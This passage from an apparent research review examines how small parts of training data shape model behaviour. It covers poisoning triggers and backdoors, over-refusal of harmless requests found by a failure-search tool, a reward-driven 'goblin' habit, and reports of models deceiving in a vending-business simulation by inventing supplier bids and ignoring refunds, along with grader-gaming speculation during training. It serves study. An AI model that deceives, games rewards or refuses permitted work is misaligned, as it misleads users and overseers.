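The order of the data matters for the same reason. If another 10,000 filler examples follow the mixture, the strength falls by 0.1% in the first case and by 63% in the second. The slow decline in Souly's clean training suggests that ordinary data weakens even a trigger, but only slightly.

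A trigger should be close to the first case because the phrase appears only in the poisoned examples, so ordinary examples don't directly contradict the poisoned response. In the Pythia models that Souly and colleagues checked, the output stayed in English without the trigger, even after a similar-looking phrase. The learned response barely affected the model's behavior on clean data, so training on that data put little pressure on the model to unlearn it.

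Training on filler weakens a persona that appears in ordinary conversation much more than one that appears only after a rare cue, because the first persona makes the filler's answers less probable and the second does not. Whether a persona survives dilution may therefore depend on the share of persona examples in the mixture if it appears on ordinary prompts, but on the number of those examples if it appears only after a cue.

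The examples also differ in content. Each poisoned document contains both the trigger and the response, so every repetition teaches the whole behaviour, whereas a biographical fact is only one clue among many. If thousands of steps of filler separate the facts, the effect of each fact has to last until the next one appears. Repeated poisoned documents only have to strengthen the same association.

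The number lists, which contained no German, provide some evidence for this. At the smaller batch sizes, 500 marked lists did not make the model answer in German, whereas Souly's attack succeeded with half as many poisoned documents in far more data. The tasks and models differ greatly, but the comparison suggests that a fixed number of examples is less likely to be enough when each one is only an indirect hint.

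A persona may be easier to install than a trigger in one respect, because the model has already learned a great deal about Hitler in pretraining, whereas nothing in ordinary text links an arbitrary phrase to gibberish. A persona might therefore need fewer examples than a trigger when there is no filler, yet still disappear sooner once filler is added. The figure of 250 documents shouldn't be read as an upper or lower bound for personas.

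### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Companies assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Each dataset also has accidental features, such as a narrow range of phrasing. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models often connect a behaviour to these features instead of to the situations where it belongs.

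The resulting mistakes can be strange. When a user asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. When a parent wrote about accidentally locking their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and concluded that the boy was a donkey.

The researchers built a search tool, SURF, to find such mistakes using only a model's answers. It starts with a written description of a failure and a list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". The features come from the training prompts of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all its post-training data.

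In each round, a language model typically writes 360 prompts that combine up to five features each. A judge model then scores the target model's answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they fail. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight:

weight of a feature = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it

The next round draws features in proportion to these weights. A search runs for up to about 20 rounds, and the researchers usually ran 15 searches in parallel to find different kinds of failure. The table shows how many of the 75 resulting prompts for each model and behaviour led to an inappropriate answer.

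| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
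| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These figures give the share of prompts kept by the search that led to a failure, not the error rate in ordinary use. A figure can be 100% even if such prompts are rare. A low figure is also ambiguous. Murray and colleagues suggest that models may apply mathematics more reliably than other behaviours, or that their search was worse at finding mathematical failures.

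The failures don't depend on one exact wording, so a user could run into them without copying the original prompts. The researchers rewrote 45 of the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Except in the mathematics search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts.

Linking a mistake to its cause requires the training data, which the companies behind the other models in the table have not released. For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues used a second tool, TURF, which starts from a bad answer and looks for a feature of the prompt that appears alongside the same behaviour in the fine-tuning data. The causes were often simple, such as a few narrow examples standing in for a broad idea, or two datasets combining to create a misleading association. The researchers also ran ablations on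 the training data to test whether these patterns caused the behaviour.

These patterns had survived a full post-training mixture, including reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. They were also conditional, which fits the effect of filler in smaller experiments. But a model that wrongly corrects arithmetic has not taken on a new identity, and the chunk of data responsible can be a whole dataset instead of a few scattered examples. The failures make it plausible that a cue-dependent persona could survive in a real mixture, though they don't show that 90 facts would be enough to produce one. Since the Tülu 3 data is public, researchers could find out how large a responsible chunk has to be by shrinking it step by step.

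### Goblins from one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that began in one optional personality and appeared throughout ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and a single mention was usually harmless. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff looked for a cause.

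The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. These users received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but accounted for 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But a third of the mentions came from conversations without the personality.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher, which OpenAI had not intended.

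It applied this reward only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The absolute rates could still differ greatly. For example, a tenfold increase could be from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

The comparison of rewards is good evidence of where the habit came from. The evidence that it spread from the Nerdy training to other conversations is weaker, because it rests mainly on two rates rising together. A matched model trained without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report one. It also doesn't give the size of the Nerdy training or its share of all training. The 2.5% is a share of ChatGPT responses, not of training data.

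The amount of data causing the behavior probably wasn't constant either. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. If rewarded outputs mention goblins more often, the next fine-tuning dataset can too, and the model trained on it will mention them even more. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Dilution experiments hold the share of such data fixed, but this feedback can increase a small share from one model to the next.

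OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The model itself may not have changed, since users could no longer select the prompt that most often produced these mentions. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered training data that contained creature words, and added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress creature mentions in GPT-5.5.

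Controlled experiments may explain the spread. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins, then replaced some of each model's internal activations with those of the same model before this training. When a model mentioned goblins mainly under its training prompt, replacing the activations at that prompt greatly reduced the behaviour. When the habit had spread to other prompts, replacing the activations at the start of the assistant's reply had a larger effect. Every conversation includes the start of a reply, so a habit stored there can appear without the original prompt.

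Their penalty for departing from the untuned model's answers also worked in reinforcement learning, on tasks where the model could exploit flaws in the reward. The model exploited those flaws 42% to 55% of the time without the penalty, but at most 0.2% of the time with it under every prompt they tested, and it kept its gains in accuracy. Nobody has reported trying this on the goblin metaphors, which are also a less obvious target because the playful style they belong to was intended.

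The case is closer to a repeated phrase than to an identity pieced together from separate facts. But it shows that behaviour nobody would object to in a single answer can survive a major model's training and appear where nobody intended it.

### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a more serious side effect. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

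Ye and colleagues describe the source as a business-skill dataset that looked like ordinary post-training data, and say the discovery came after deployment. Anthropic's explanation refers to training environments, which are usually simulated tasks where a model acts and receives a reward, but doesn't describe their content. If a model received more reward in those tasks for misleading other agents, the training rewarded dishonesty directly and wasn't innocuous. The result would be much more surprising if the tasks rewarded only honest negotiation.

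The explanation is a few sentences long and omits the amount of business training, its share of the total, and how Anthropic established the cause. The phrase "contributed to" also allows for other causes.

The public evidence comes mainly from Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs, the company that runs the simulation, reviewed the behaviour of Opus 4.8 and found no clear cases of the misconduct seen in earlier models. But Opus 4.8 also made less money:

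| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic attributes the weaker results to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Removing the training therefore seems to have taken away some useful skills along with the dishonesty. Anthropic is working on replacement training that keeps the model's behaviour ethical.

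The size of that cost is uncertain. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs suggests that memory problems lowered the balance at the Max setting. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens there as at High, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. The difference at High probably better reflects how much the business training helped, though the two models also differ in other ways.

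Those other differences also make it hard to attribute the improvement in honesty to a single change. Andon Labs had reported deceptive business practices in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was more honest, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. Claude Opus 5 later set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

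If those models did not receive the same business training, something else can produce similar behaviour, but if some of them did, their results would support Anthropic's explanation. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the business tasks and one without, and compare their honesty in the simulation and in unrelated conversations. Anthropic may have run such a test internally, but it doesn't mention one in its published explanation.

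### Unreported datasets without side effects

The goblin and business-training cases both became public because a model behaved badly. Developers rarely publish lists of datasets they checked and found harmless, so these cases can't show how often a dataset of a given size causes trouble. The automated search for datasets with side effects doesn't show this either because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, its datasets are synthetic and small compared with production data, and their effects may not carry over to real training.

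Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8 contains something closer to a negative result. The company sampled several hundred thousand records from reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of them, or several hundred, the model had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic considered this a concerning trend but found no accompanying increase in unwanted behaviour. Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its own success than earlier models did.

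This isn't a clean example of a small share having no effect, because the 0.1% describes what the model did during training, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the speculation earned a higher reward. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview check a draft of the assessment, and its review noted that no evaluation specifically tested for attempts to game training. An effect could therefore have gone unnoticed.

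Developers could provide much better evidence by choosing which datasets to ablate before they know of any side effect. They could leave out randomly chosen datasets, one at a time, and report every result, which would show how often ordinary data changes a model's character. Retraining a large model that many times would be expensive, but a smaller model trained on the same mixture could give a first estimate.
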